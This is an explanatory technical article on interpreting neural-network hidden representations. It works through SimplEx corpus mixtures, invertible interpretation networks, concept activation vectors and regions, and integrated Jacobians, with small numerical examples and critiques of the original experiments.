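# Explaining hidden-layer representations with example corpora and invertible interpretation networks

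## Hidden representations and the ways to explain them

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The first list is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and the last is the output, such as one score per possible label. The lists in between are called hidden (or latent) representations. They contain the information the network uses to reach its answer, but nothing in them indicates what the numbers mean.

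Crabbé's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability of Neural Networks Latent Representations* (2024), describes a field that historically explained networks' outputs and left their hidden representations unexplored. Two earlier approaches explain these representations directly. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which describes a hidden representation as a mixture of the representations of known examples. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020), from Heidelberg University, presented a second network, trained to translate the representation into separate meaningful parts and back. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) extended this second approach to the information a network discards.

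### A classifier of coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The Heidelberg group coloured them at random to make ColorMNIST. In the version that Rombach and colleagues used, the digit and the background each get an independent random colour. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 2,352 numbers.

Esser and colleagues trained a network to name the digit in such images, and it is right about 97% of the time. Five convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) reduce the image x to a vector h of 64 numbers. A single linear layer, the classification head, then turns h into ten scores, and the highest score decides the answer. Write g for the layers up to the vector and l for the head:

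h = g(x), and f(x) = l(h) = Ah + b,

where A is a table of 10 by 64 weights and b is a list of ten constants. The vector h is the hidden representation to be explained. Everything the network uses to decide passes through those 64 numbers.

There is no reason to expect each coordinate of h to match a single concept, with coordinate 12 large for sevens and coordinate 40 large for red. The score for "seven" is a weighted sum of all 64 coordinates, and the same coordinates feed the other nine scores. This network also has no non-linear step between the last convolution and the head, so one can multiply h by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix by absorbing the matrix into the last convolution and undoing it in the head. This can change every coordinate without changing any prediction, so a network whose coordinates each match one concept is no more accurate than an equivalent network whose coordinates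 mix them.

In distributed coding, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many coordinates, and a single coordinate takes part in many concepts. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured this in AlexNet, an older and much-studied image classifier, using over 60,000 images annotated for 1,197 concepts. For each concept, it compared the best single filter in a layer with a learned weighted combination of all the layer's filters. At detecting whether an image contained the concept, the combination did at least as well for 85% to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer. A combination can always put all its weight on one filter, so it should lose only when it has too few examples to learn from. The size of the gaps is therefore better evidence of distributed coding than the percentage of concepts. Even for colours, which seem like an easy case, combinations beat single filters by up to a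 factor of four.

It was also common for a single filter to respond to several concepts. One filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, around 15% of filters were each the best available filter for at least 20 concepts.

Some coordinates of a trained network do correspond to something recognisable, though too few to read a vector one number at a time. Rombach and colleagues cite earlier work in which rotating the axes of a representation made it less interpretable.

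### Invariance

In ColorMNIST, colour is independent of the digit. An ideal digit classifier would map a red seven and a green seven of the same shape to the same vector h. Colour would then be an invariance of the representation, a property of the input that can change without changing h. Many different images would therefore share one vector, so no calculation on h alone could recover the original image.

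Real networks only partly achieve this. Comparing the classifier with an autoencoder shows how. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together, an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder for ColorMNIST has to keep the colour to rebuild the image correctly. Esser and colleagues gave their autoencoder and classifier the same encoder design and a 64-number representation each, then estimated how many dimensions to reserve for each concept.

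| Network | Digit | Colour | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The shares change in the expected direction, but the classifier's colour share is 11, not zero. These shares are relative and based on a rough correlation score, so the 11 does not measure how much colour information survives. Other evidence suggests that some usually does. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) examined networks trained on one feature of an image while other, irrelevant features varied. It reports that the irrelevant features became harder to read from the hidden layers than they were in an untrained network, but stayed readable above chance. An untrained network passes on a good deal of its input, and training suppresses only part of it.

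The claim that the digit classifier is invariant to colour can also be true of its predictions but false of its hidden representation h. The classifier's head maps the 64 numbers in h to ten scores, so h can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing any score. If colour affected h only along those directions, the predictions would not depend on colour even though h still contained it.

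Whether a network should discard colour depends on its task. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), researchers shifted the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and blue. They could reconstruct the colour accurately even from the last layer of AlexNet, which makes sense for a network that has to recognise fruit. Colour is also useful in another dataset, ColorMNIST. In *Learning Interpretable Fair Representations* (2024), its training labels indicate whether a digit is above or below 4.5, but a quarter of them are flipped. Colour agrees with the resulting label 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so a classifier does better by using colour. The Heidelberg dataset has no such link between colour and label.

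### Three questions about one vector

Suppose the classifier labels a smudged red digit as a 7. A user might first want to know which familiar images the network places close to this one. SimplEx shows this by expressing the digit's hidden representation h as a mix of known images, for example roughly 60% one 7, 30% another 7 and 10% a 1. This requires someone to choose the known images, but not to name any concepts.

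A different user wants to know which concepts the vector contains, such as the digit, the colour, and perhaps the slant of the stroke. The invertible translator of Esser and colleagues separates these concepts by rewriting h as blocks of numbers called factors, one for each named concept and one for whatever is left over. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, gives a good standard for a concept's block, which should be complete (everything about the concept can be read from it) and exclusive (nothing else can be read from it).

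The remaining question is which inputs would have produced the same vector h. This cannot be determined from h alone, because it depends on information that h lacks. Rombach and colleagues therefore use a separate autoencoder, whose code includes the colour, and learn which codes are plausible for a given h. If decoding several of these codes gives images of sevens with the same shape but different colours, then h determines the shape but not the colour.

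These answers are not interchangeable. SimplEx might explain the red seven with a mixture of blue sevens, which would be a good explanation if the network had discarded colour. A user who took the blue images to show the input's colour would be misled.

### Post-hoc explanation and two kinds of black box

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained network without changing it. This lets the user keep the accuracy of the original model. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that a separate method produces such an explanation, so it can misrepresent how the model really works.

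Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers this drawback too serious wherever decisions seriously affect people. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. She proposes building models that people can understand from the start. Crabbé and colleagues, writing three years later, hold that using only such models often reduces accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and her case is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Hidden representations matter most when the input is raw pixels, so the case for explaining them after the fact is stronger there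 than in her courtroom examples.

Her argument also applies differently to the methods here, because it is mainly about a second model that imitates the first one's predictions. SimplEx and the invertible translator start from the network's own vector h. An invertible translation of h loses no information, so the doubt is instead whether a block labelled "colour" really holds colour.

"Black box" also has more than one meaning. Rudin uses it both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. In discussions of audits, it often means a system that outsiders can only query. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts that kind of access with access to a system's weights, activations and gradients. The digit classifier is a black box only because it is hard to understand, since anyone with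 the trained network can print h. Both approaches need h, so an auditor who can only send images and receive labels cannot use either of them on such a "query-only" model.

### Feature scores, concept vectors and concept regions

The most common post-hoc explanations score the input features. For an image, they map how much each pixel mattered to the prediction. Such a map can show that the network relied on the crossbar of a seven, but Crabbé and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why those pixels matter. Other methods score training examples by the effect of removing them, but the same authors point out that it is unclear how to rebuild a prediction from those scores.

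Concept activation vectors work on the hidden layer instead. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, and train a linear classifier to tell their hidden vectors apart. The concept activation vector w is the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane, pointing to the striped side. To ask whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they compute how fast the zebra score rises as h moves along w, which is the dot product of w with the gradient of the score. The summary score is the share of zebra images for which this number is positive. (In the digit classifier the head is linear, so the gradient is the same for every image and the share for any one w can only be 0 or 1.)

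Any set of images yields a vector, even a meaningless set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. This precaution is necessary because a linear classifier can separate its training samples perfectly when the vectors have far more dimensions than there are samples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that this happened for all 148 concepts tested.

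A concept may also not lie along a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to make the four animals linearly separable, but it does not have to put the two striped animals on one side of a plane and the two plain ones on the other. The paper replaces the plane with a curved boundary, using a kernel classifier that labels a vector by its closeness to examples with and without the concept. The concept becomes a region of the hidden space, and the score for a class is the share of its images that fall inside that region. On MNIST, with concepts such as "contains a loop", these scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the true share of images showing the concept, compared with 0.60 for concept vectors. On bird photographs, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.52.

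The comparison is a bit unfair, since a region score estimates exactly that share, while a vector score measures the sensitivity of the prediction. A more general worry is that a more flexible classifier can find more information in any representation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about this. Some want the simplest possible classifier, so that its success can be attributed to the representation, and others want the most powerful one, so that it misses no information.

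Concept vectors and regions describe only part of h. They test whether one concept at a time is present or matters, and the combined results do not reconstruct the whole vector. Directions for related concepts also overlap. Kim and colleagues note that the directions for brown hair and black hair are far from perpendicular, so moving h along one also moves it along the other. The two approaches here try to account for the whole vector. SimplEx rebuilds h from known examples and reports the error. The invertible translator preserves all the information in h's 64 numbers, including a block for information that no named factor covers, so a user can change one factor and compute the resulting h.

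## Expressing a hidden representation as a mixture of known examples

To explain a prediction, SimplEx needs the trained network, the test case and a corpus, which is a set of known examples that the user picks. It runs all of them through the layers g. The test case becomes the hidden vector h, and the C corpus examples become h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_C. SimplEx then searches for weights w₁ to w_C that bring the mixture

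ĥ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_C h_C

as close as possible to h. No weight may be negative and together they must add up to one, so a user can read them as shares. The calculation makes no use of the corpus examples' labels.

### Why SimplEx mixes hidden vectors and not inputs

Mixing the inputs would be simpler, for example by describing one seven as a blend of the pixels of other sevens, but the same weights would not apply to the predictions because the layers of a network are not linear. An example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit h = max(0, x) and the output 3h. The hidden unit is a ReLU, a very common non-linear step. The inputs −2 and 2 give the outputs 0 and 6, which average to 3, but the average input is 0, which gives the output 0.

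Mixing the hidden values works. They are 0 and 2, their average is 1, and the output for a hidden value of 1 is 3, as it should be. This is because the last step, from h to the output, is linear. Crabbé and colleagues therefore assume that the last hidden layer maps linearly to the output, as it does in the digit classifier, where l(h) = Ah + b. Under that assumption,

l(ĥ) = w₁l(h₁) + w₂l(h₂) + … + w_C l(h_C),

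so the weights that rebuild the hidden vector also rebuild the output. The constant b causes no difficulty because the weights add up to one.

A user can run the same search on an earlier hidden layer. The layers after it are non-linear, so the weights still describe the hidden vector but no longer divide the prediction among the examples.

Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax is not linear, so SimplEx leaves it out and treats the scores as the output. The weights are therefore shares of the scores, not of the probabilities. Suppose a two-class network scores class A 4 points above class B for one corpus example and scores the classes equally for another. The probabilities of class A are then 98% and 50%. An equal mixture of the two examples gives class A a 2-point lead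 and a probability of 88%, whereas the two probabilities average 74%.

### The corpus hull and the residual

The corpus hull is the region of the hidden space made up of all the mixtures that a corpus allows. For three corpus vectors in two dimensions, the hull is the triangle with those vectors at its corners. Suppose the corpus vectors are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and the test vector is (1,2). Only (4,0) has a nonzero first coordinate, so its weight must be 1/4. Only (0,4) has a nonzero second coordinate, so its weight must be 1/2. The remaining 1/4 goes to (0,0), and the mixture matches the test vector exactly.

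The test vector (3,3) lies outside the triangle, since the coordinates of any point inside add up to at most 4. SimplEx therefore approximates it with the nearest point in the triangle, (2,2), using weights 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The distance between the two points, √2 or about 1.41, is the corpus residual, which measures how much of the test vector the corpus fails to account for.

Allowing negative weights would remove the error, since the weights −1/2, 3/4 and 3/4 add up to one and give exactly (3,3). But a weight of −1/2 on an image is hard to interpret as an explanation. The residual would also no longer be useful as a warning, because weights of either sign can rebuild any vector given enough varied corpus examples.

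The residual limits the error in the output too. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Material*, prove that

‖l(ĥ) − l(h)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ · r,

where r is the residual and ‖l‖ is the largest factor by which the linear output step can stretch a vector. Suppose the output is the sum of the two coordinates, which corresponds to an output head of (1,1). The true output for (3,3) is 6 and the mixture (2,2) gives 4, an error of 2. The head can stretch a vector by at most √2, and √2 times √2 is also 2, so the error is exactly as large as the bound permits. If the output is instead the difference of the coordinates, a head of (1,−1), both vectors give 0 and the error is 0. The residual is still √2.

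So a small residual guarantees a small error in the scores (for a given head), but a mixture can reproduce the scores exactly and still approximate the hidden vector poorly. Like the digit classifier, the MNIST network in the SimplEx experiments has many independent directions (at least 40 out of 50) in which h can change without affecting any score. This probably helps explain why Crabbé and colleagues found hidden vectors harder to approximate than outputs.

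The residual also depends on the scale of each hidden coordinate, which is partly arbitrary, because doubling a ReLU unit's values and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Doubling the second coordinate in the example turns the corpus into (0,0), (4,0) and (0,8) and the test vector into (3,6). The nearest point of the hull is now (1.4, 5.2), and the mixture weights change from 0, 1/2 and 1/2 to 0, 0.35 and 0.65. So two networks that agree on every input can have different SimplEx explanations for the same test case. This problem only affects vectors outside the hull, because an exact mixture, such as the one for (1,2), stays exact with the same weights under any rescaling.

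Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether the residual can identify cases unfamiliar to the network. They trained a classifier on digits, took a corpus of 1,000 digits, and sorted 100 new digits and 100 handwritten letters by residual. The letters tended to come first, but sorting by the error of a simple nearest-neighbour average found them about as well. In a similar test, they trained a forecasting network on one kind of artificial time series and tested it on a second kind that oscillated. There the SimplEx residual separated the two kinds better than the nearest-neighbour error did.

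### How SimplEx computes the weights

Finding the nearest point in the hull is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. SimplEx solves it by gradually adjusting a number for each corpus example, called a pre-weight, which may be positive or negative. Softmax turns the pre-weights into positive weights that add up to one, so every step of the search produces a valid mixture.

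All the pre-weights start at zero, which gives every corpus example the same weight, 1/C. SimplEx computes the mixture and its squared distance from h. Adam, a standard optimiser, then adjusts the pre-weights to reduce this distance, with a step-size setting of 0.001. SimplEx repeats these steps, then returns the weights and the residual. Stopping too early can only make the residual too large, because every mixture lies in the hull and so can't be closer to h than the hull's nearest point.

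Softmax never returns an exact zero, so a corpus of 1,000 images yields 1,000 positive weights, most of them tiny. To get a short explanation, Crabbé and colleagues add a penalty meant to leave only K examples with a noticeable weight. The penalty applies only to the C − K smallest weights, where C is the number of examples in the corpus. Penalising the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, the usual way to make weights vanish, would have no effect here because that sum is always one.

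The paper is inconsistent about what the penalty acts on. According to a footnote, it makes the smallest weights vanish, but the printed formula applies it to the pre-weights. A pre-weight of zero does not produce a weight of zero. A weight vanishes only when its pre-weight is far below the others, and the printed formula would work against this by pulling the smallest pre-weights up towards zero. For example, with 1,000 corpus examples and 995 pre-weights at exactly zero, the other five would each need a pre-weight of about 9.9 to hold 99% of the total weight between them. The formula is probably a notational slip, because a penalty on the weights themselves has the intended effect directly.

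Even in the sensible version, the penalty can make the search settle on a set of K examples that is not the best one, because the sum of the smallest weights is not a convex function. The penalty is also optional. The introductory example in Crabbé's published code package, *SimplEx*, explains ten digits with a corpus of 100 and sets the regularisation factor to 0, which should switch the penalty off.

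### When several mixtures fit equally well

The nearest point of the hull is unique, but the weights that produce it may not be. If we add a fourth vector, (2,2), to the corpus in the example, the old weights for (1,2) still work, with 1/4 on (0,0), 1/4 on (4,0), 1/2 on (0,4) and 0 on (2,2). The weights 1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, in the same order, also produce (1,2), as does any weighted average of the two solutions. Only the weight of (0,0) is therefore fixed. The weight of (4,0) can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, and the weight of (2,2) anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

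Suppose the four vectors belong to images of a 1, a 9, an upright 7 and a slanted 7, in that order. One mixture then explains the test image as half 7, a quarter 9 and a quarter 1. The other explains it as three quarters 7 and a quarter 1, with no 9. Both have zero residual, but a user who wants to know whether the network represents the image as partly a 9 would get opposite answers from them. Preferring the mixture with fewer examples does not help choose one, because both use three.

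Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge the problem and state that the weights are unique if the corpus vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no corpus vector is a combination of the others with coefficients (of either sign) that add up to one. If two different sets of weights gave the same mixture, their differences would add up to zero, and so would the corpus vectors weighted by those differences, which is impossible if the vectors are affinely independent. In the example, (2,2) is half of (4,0) plus half of (0,4), so the enlarged corpus fails the condition. A user can build a corpus that meets it by adding examples one at a time and rejecting any whose vector is such a combination of those already included.

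Such a corpus has to be small, however, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most d + 1 affinely independent vectors. The hidden layers in the two main experiments have 50 units, so the limit is 51 examples. The corpora contain 100 patients and 1,000 images, so the guarantee does not cover the paper's own explanations.

Non-unique weights are mainly a problem for test vectors inside the hull. Any point strictly inside can be written as a mixture that gives every corpus example positive weight. If the corpus is redundant, one can then shift a little weight between examples without changing the mixture, so the weights are never unique. For a test vector outside the hull, the nearest point lies on a boundary face with only some of the corpus vectors at its corners. These are often few enough to be affinely independent, in which case only one set of weights is possible. The residual is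 therefore a poor guide to whether the weights are unique, since it takes its best possible value, zero, for test vectors inside the hull.

Repeating the calculation does not reveal the ambiguity either, because the pre-weights always start at zero and a second run with the same settings should return the same weights. A user could easily mistake this consistency for reliability. A better check would be to compute the smallest and largest weight each corpus example can have without increasing the residual, which is a standard linear programming problem.

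How much harm this does depends on the corpus. If two sevens have almost the same hidden representation and look alike to the user, it hardly matters how SimplEx divides the weight between them, but it does matter when the interchangeable examples differ in a way the user cares about, like the 9 above. The ReLU units in these networks also narrow the choice of mixtures somewhat. Their values are never negative, so if a unit is zero for the test case, an exact mixture can only contain examples for which that unit is also zero.

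### How many examples a good approximation needs

Crabbé and colleagues measured the accuracy of the mixtures on two tasks. The first used records of 240,486 prostate cancer patients from SEER, an American cancer registry. Because 93.8% of these patients survived or died of something else, the researchers drew a balanced subset of 42,000 and trained a small network to predict death from the cancer, with 85% to 86% accuracy. The second task was to recognise MNIST digits. For each task, they picked a corpus at random from the training data (100 patients or 1,000 images), approximated the hidden vectors of new cases using K corpus examples, and varied K. They ran each experiment ten times, with a newly trained network and a new corpus each time.

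They measured accuracy with R², which is one minus the ratio of the approximations' summed squared errors to the summed squared distances of the test vectors from their average. A perfect approximation scores 1, using the average for every case scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

On both tasks, SimplEx scored close to 1 for the hidden vectors and for the outputs, and it stopped improving at about five examples. That is few for a 50-dimensional space, where the general mathematical guarantee is only that 51 corpus vectors are enough to reach any point of the hull.

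The main comparison was with nearest neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018) puts a prediction in context by finding the examples closest to it in the hidden space, with the aim of making deep learning more confident, interpretable and robust. It was not designed to rebuild hidden vectors. Crabbé and colleagues turned the idea into two baselines, which average the K nearest corpus vectors either equally or with weights inversely proportional to distance. The small example from before shows how these differ from SimplEx for the test vector (1,2):

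| Method | Weights on (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) | Mixture | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearest, equal weights | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | (0, 2) | 1.00 |
| Three nearest, equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.75 |
| Three nearest, weighted by distance | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 | (0.95, 1.53) | 0.48 |
| SimplEx | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | (1, 2) | 0 |

The two closest vectors, (0,0) and (0,4), are equally far from the test vector, so both baselines must give them equal weight. SimplEx can give one twice the weight of the other because it uses the vectors' positions relative to each other, not only their distances from the test vector.

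In the experiments, the baselines did best with a small number of neighbours (seven on the patient data) and got steadily worse as more were added, because they had to include increasingly irrelevant examples. SimplEx can give such examples almost no weight, so a larger K doesn't worsen its results. Its results also varied less between runs.

SimplEx's win in this comparison is unsurprising, because any average of corpus vectors lies in the corpus hull, and SimplEx searches for the point of the hull closest to h. If the search works and K is not limited, no nearest-neighbour average can have a smaller error in the hidden space. The more informative result is that five examples are enough.

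A score near 1 is also easier to reach than it sounds. The last hidden layer of a good classifier tends to separate the classes well, so much of the variation that R² measures is between classes, and a mixture of typical sevens would get a fairly good score for any seven. In a further experiment with artificial time series, even the nearest-neighbour averages scored about 0.96 or higher for the hidden vectors. R² also measures only how closely the mixture matches the hidden vector. Two mixtures of different examples that give the same vector get the same score, so these results are not evidence that the weights are right.

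### Representer points and influence functions

Crabbé and colleagues also compared SimplEx with two methods for tracing predictions back to training data. Both did very badly, but neither was designed for this task.

The first, representer points (Yeh and colleagues, 2018), relies on a fact about trained networks. Training often includes a penalty on large network weights, with a strength λ. When training has fully converged, the pull of this penalty exactly balances the pull of the N training examples. It follows that the output layer is a sum over those examples, and so is every output:

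l(h) = 1/(2λN) · Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)(hᵢ · h).

Here zᵢ is the true label of training example i, pᵢ is the network's prediction for it, and hᵢ · h is the dot product of its hidden vector with the test case's hidden vector h. An example contributes a lot if the network still gets it partly wrong and its hidden vector is aligned with h. The contributions can be negative and do not add up to one. They are meant to show which training examples raised or lowered a score.

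To use this as a baseline, Crabbé and colleagues replaced the sum over the whole training set with a sum over the corpus. The resulting R² for the outputs averaged about −66 million on the cancer data and −7.2 on MNIST, with a spread between runs almost as large as the averages. They suggest the fit was poor because the formula requires the entire training set and requires training to have reached a point where the gradient is zero, which rarely happens in deep networks.

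The formula also suggests why one score is so much worse than the other. It divides by 2λ, and λ was 0.00001 for the cancer network and 0.1 for the digit network. Any error in the sum is therefore multiplied by 50,000 in the first case and by 5 in the second. R² squares the errors, so this difference alone could make the cancer score worse by a factor of 100 million. The actual factor was about 9 million. The enormous negative score is thus mostly due to the small λ and does not measure how much better SimplEx explains the network. The comparison also affected the digit network, which needed the strong penalty for the formula to apply. Its accuracy was 94% to 96%, whereas the same network exceeds 99% without the penalty.

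Influence functions (Koh and Liang, 2017) score training examples by the effect of removing them, which helps to find mislabelled or especially valuable data. The scores do not yield a mixture, so Crabbé and colleagues constructed one for each MNIST test image by taking the K corpus examples with the highest positive scores and scaling those scores into weights that add up to one. Over five runs, they found that these mixtures approximated the hidden vectors much less well than SimplEx did, and concluded that influence scores are unsuitable for this purpose.

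That conclusion is fair but unsurprising. The procedure discards all the examples with negative scores, although identifying them is half of the method's purpose. An image almost identical to the test case can also have very little influence if the training set contains hundreds like it and the network would have learned the same thing without it.

In SimplEx, a weight of 60% on a corpus image means that the network represents the test case as similar to that image. That image may not have been in the training data, so the weight does not show that the network learned its answer from the image. Influence functions or representer points are better tools than SimplEx for investigating where a prediction came from.

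### Autoencoders and larger networks

The original experiments used hidden layers of 50 units, or 100 for the time series. Crabbé and colleagues suggested applying SimplEx to networks trained without labels, such as autoencoders, as a next step. The later software package lfxai includes SimplEx for this purpose, alongside nearest neighbours and influence functions, and the introductory example in its documentation explains an MNIST autoencoder. SimplEx can still describe an image's hidden representation in an autoencoder as a mixture of others, but the decoder is usually non-linear, so decoding the mixture will not in general give the same mixture of the decoded images.

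Linearity is less of an obstacle in large language models, since most of them end with a linear step from the last hidden vector to a score for each possible next token. The number of dimensions is the bigger difference. If the hidden layer has 4,000 units and the corpus has 1,000 examples, the corpus vectors could easily be affinely independent, which would make the weights unique. But the hull would have at most 999 dimensions, and a new hidden vector would almost never lie in it exactly. The residual would matter much more than it does for a small digit classifier, and so would the arbitrary units of distance used to measure it. The R² scores from 50-unit layers give little indication of how large the residual would be.

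## Finding which input features link the examples to the test case

Suppose SimplEx describes a prostate cancer patient as a mixture of two known patients, weighted 60% and 40%. A doctor learns from the weights that the network represents the new patient as similar to those two, but not whether age, tumour stage or treatment is responsible. Crabbé and colleagues therefore added a second step, which scores every feature (a pixel, or an entry in a patient's record) of every corpus example by how far it moves the hidden representation towards that of the test case.

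### Integrated and projected Jacobians

A movement needs a starting point, so the user first picks a baseline input x⁰, such as a completely black image. Its hidden vector is h⁰ = g(x⁰). Because the corpus weights add up to one, an exact mixture also divides the shift from the baseline to the test case among the corpus examples:

h − h⁰ = w₁(h₁ − h⁰) + w₂(h₂ − h⁰) + … + w_C(h_C − h⁰).

The next step is to divide each example's own shift, h_c − h⁰, among its features. SimplEx moves the input along a straight line from the baseline to the corpus example x_c, changing all the features together. At each point on the line, the derivative ∂g/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which the hidden vector changes with feature i. The integrated Jacobian is the average of this rate along the line, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

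j_c,i = (x_c,i − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at x⁰ + t(x_c − x⁰).

This is a vector with as many coordinates as h. To get a single score, SimplEx projects it on the test case's shift from the baseline:

p_c,i = (h − h⁰) · j_c,i / ‖h − h⁰‖².

A feature with a positive projected Jacobian moves the representation in the direction of the test case, and one with a negative value moves it the opposite way. If the value is zero, the movement is at right angles to that direction.

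The integrated Jacobians, each multiplied by its example's corpus weight, add up to h − h⁰, and the projected Jacobians, weighted in the same way, add up to 1. The first sum follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At every point on the line, the features' contributions add up to the total rate of change of g, so over the whole line they add up to h_c − h⁰. Adding these shifts, weighted by the corpus weights, gives h − h⁰. The second sum follows because projecting h − h⁰ onto itself gives 1. One can therefore read w_c · p_c,i as the share of the shift h − h⁰ that comes from feature i of example c.

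Both rules assume an exact mixture. In the earlier example, the nearest mixture to the test vector (3,3) was (2,2), so with a baseline at (0,0), the shares add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

For example, suppose a network maps two inputs to the hidden vector g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², x₁ + x₂). The baseline is (0,0), and the corpus example (2,1) has the hidden vector (4,3). On the line between them, the derivative for the first feature is (4t, 1), which averages (2,1). Multiplying this average by the feature's change of 2 gives its contribution, (4,2). The second feature contributes (0,1), for a total of (4,3). If the test vector is also (4,3), the projections of the two contributions onto it are 22/25 = 0.88 and 3/25 = 0.12.

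The scores change with the test case. Suppose the corpus also contains the input (0,1), with hidden vector (0,1), and the test vector is (2,2), an equal mixture of the two examples.

| Corpus example | Feature | Integrated Jacobian | Projected Jacobian | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | First | (4,2) | 1.5 | 75% |
| (2,1) | Second | (0,1) | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| (0,1) | First | (0,0) | 0 | 0% |
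| (0,1) | Second | (0,1) | 0.25 | 12.5% |

A projected Jacobian can exceed 1, as in the first row, because a single example can overshoot the test vector before its weight scales it down.

### The test case's own features

The formula uses the test case only through its hidden vector h. The highlighted pixels belong to the corpus image, and the test image may not have similar ones. In the small network, the test input (−2,5) has the same hidden vector, (4,3), as the example (2,1). SimplEx would explain the test input entirely by that example and give 88% of the credit to the example's first feature, although the test input's first feature has the opposite sign. The same calculation along the line from the baseline to the test input gives its two features contributions of (4,−2) and (0,5), or 40% and 60%.

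A later method for comparing texts fills this gap by scoring pairs of features, one from each input. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes how Moeller and colleagues extended integrated gradients in this way to networks that encode two texts and compare the results. In the small network, the score of a pair is the dot product of the two integrated Jacobians:

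| | First feature of (2,1) | Second feature of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| First feature of (−2,5) | 12 | −2 |
| Second feature of (−2,5) | 10 | 5 |

The four scores add up to exactly 25, the dot product of the two hidden vectors, because the baseline's hidden vector is zero. The columns add up to 22 and 3, which are the projected Jacobians before division by 25. Unlike SimplEx, the table also shows that much of the first column comes from a different feature of the test input. For real text encoders, the survey reports that the exact version requires fine-tuning the model, while an approximate version works on any existing model and correlates well enough with the exact one. Fine-tuning is a drawback for a post-hoc method because the user then explains an altered network.

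### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, an older and widely used method, applies the same integral along the same line to one output of the network instead of to the hidden vector. When the output layer is linear, multiplying the integrated Jacobian by the output weights gives the integrated gradient. The constant b cancels because it doesn't affect changes in the output.

The reverse is impossible unless the hidden vector has only one coordinate. If the small network's output is its first hidden coordinate minus twice its second, the first feature of (2,1) gets an integrated gradient of 4 − 2·2 = 0, although it accounts for 88% of the movement in the hidden space. Integrated gradients also give a corpus image the same pixel scores for every test case, whereas projected Jacobians depend on h.

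In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Crabbé and colleagues used 200 points along the line and found that adding more did not noticeably improve precision.

### The choice of baseline

Crabbé and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information, where one exists. For MNIST, they use a black image. A patient record without information makes little sense, so for the cancer data they use a patient with the average value of every feature.

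The choice of baseline can reverse the explanation. In the small network, changing the baseline from (0,0) to (2,0) reduces the first feature's score from 0.88 to 0 and raises the second's from 0.12 to 1. The corpus example (2,1) and the new baseline have the same value for the first feature, so the first feature explains none of the difference between them.

Real baselines also give a score of zero to any feature that matches the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every pixel that is black in the corpus image scores exactly zero, so the score can't highlight the gap on the left side of a 3, even though that gap distinguishes it from an 8. If the baseline is the average patient and the average age is 67, a 67-year-old's age scores zero, however much the network relies on age.

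The average patient is also an odd input. The cancer network has 26 inputs, apparently because each category of treatment, grade and stage is a separate yes-or-no number. If so, the average patient has received a fraction of every treatment, and the line from this patient to a real one passes through combinations absent from the training data.

Some inputs have no obvious empty value. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) studied networks that turn a geographical location into a hidden vector, using a method that needs a null input for comparison. Every location is valid, so the study used the north pole as the null input because most training sets contain little or no data there. This is a sensible heuristic, but a network's output is also least predictable where it had no training data.

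### The masking test

Crabbé and colleagues tested the projected Jacobians on MNIST with 500 corpus images and 100 test images. For each test image, they blackened the n highest-scoring pixels in every corpus image, recomputed the hidden vectors and measured how much the corpus residual increased. A large increase means that the approximation of h depended on those pixels. They repeated this with the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

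When few pixels were masked, choosing them with the projected Jacobians increased the residual significantly more than choosing them with the other method. The two methods did equally well when many pixels were masked, probably because a large mask removes most of the digit either way.

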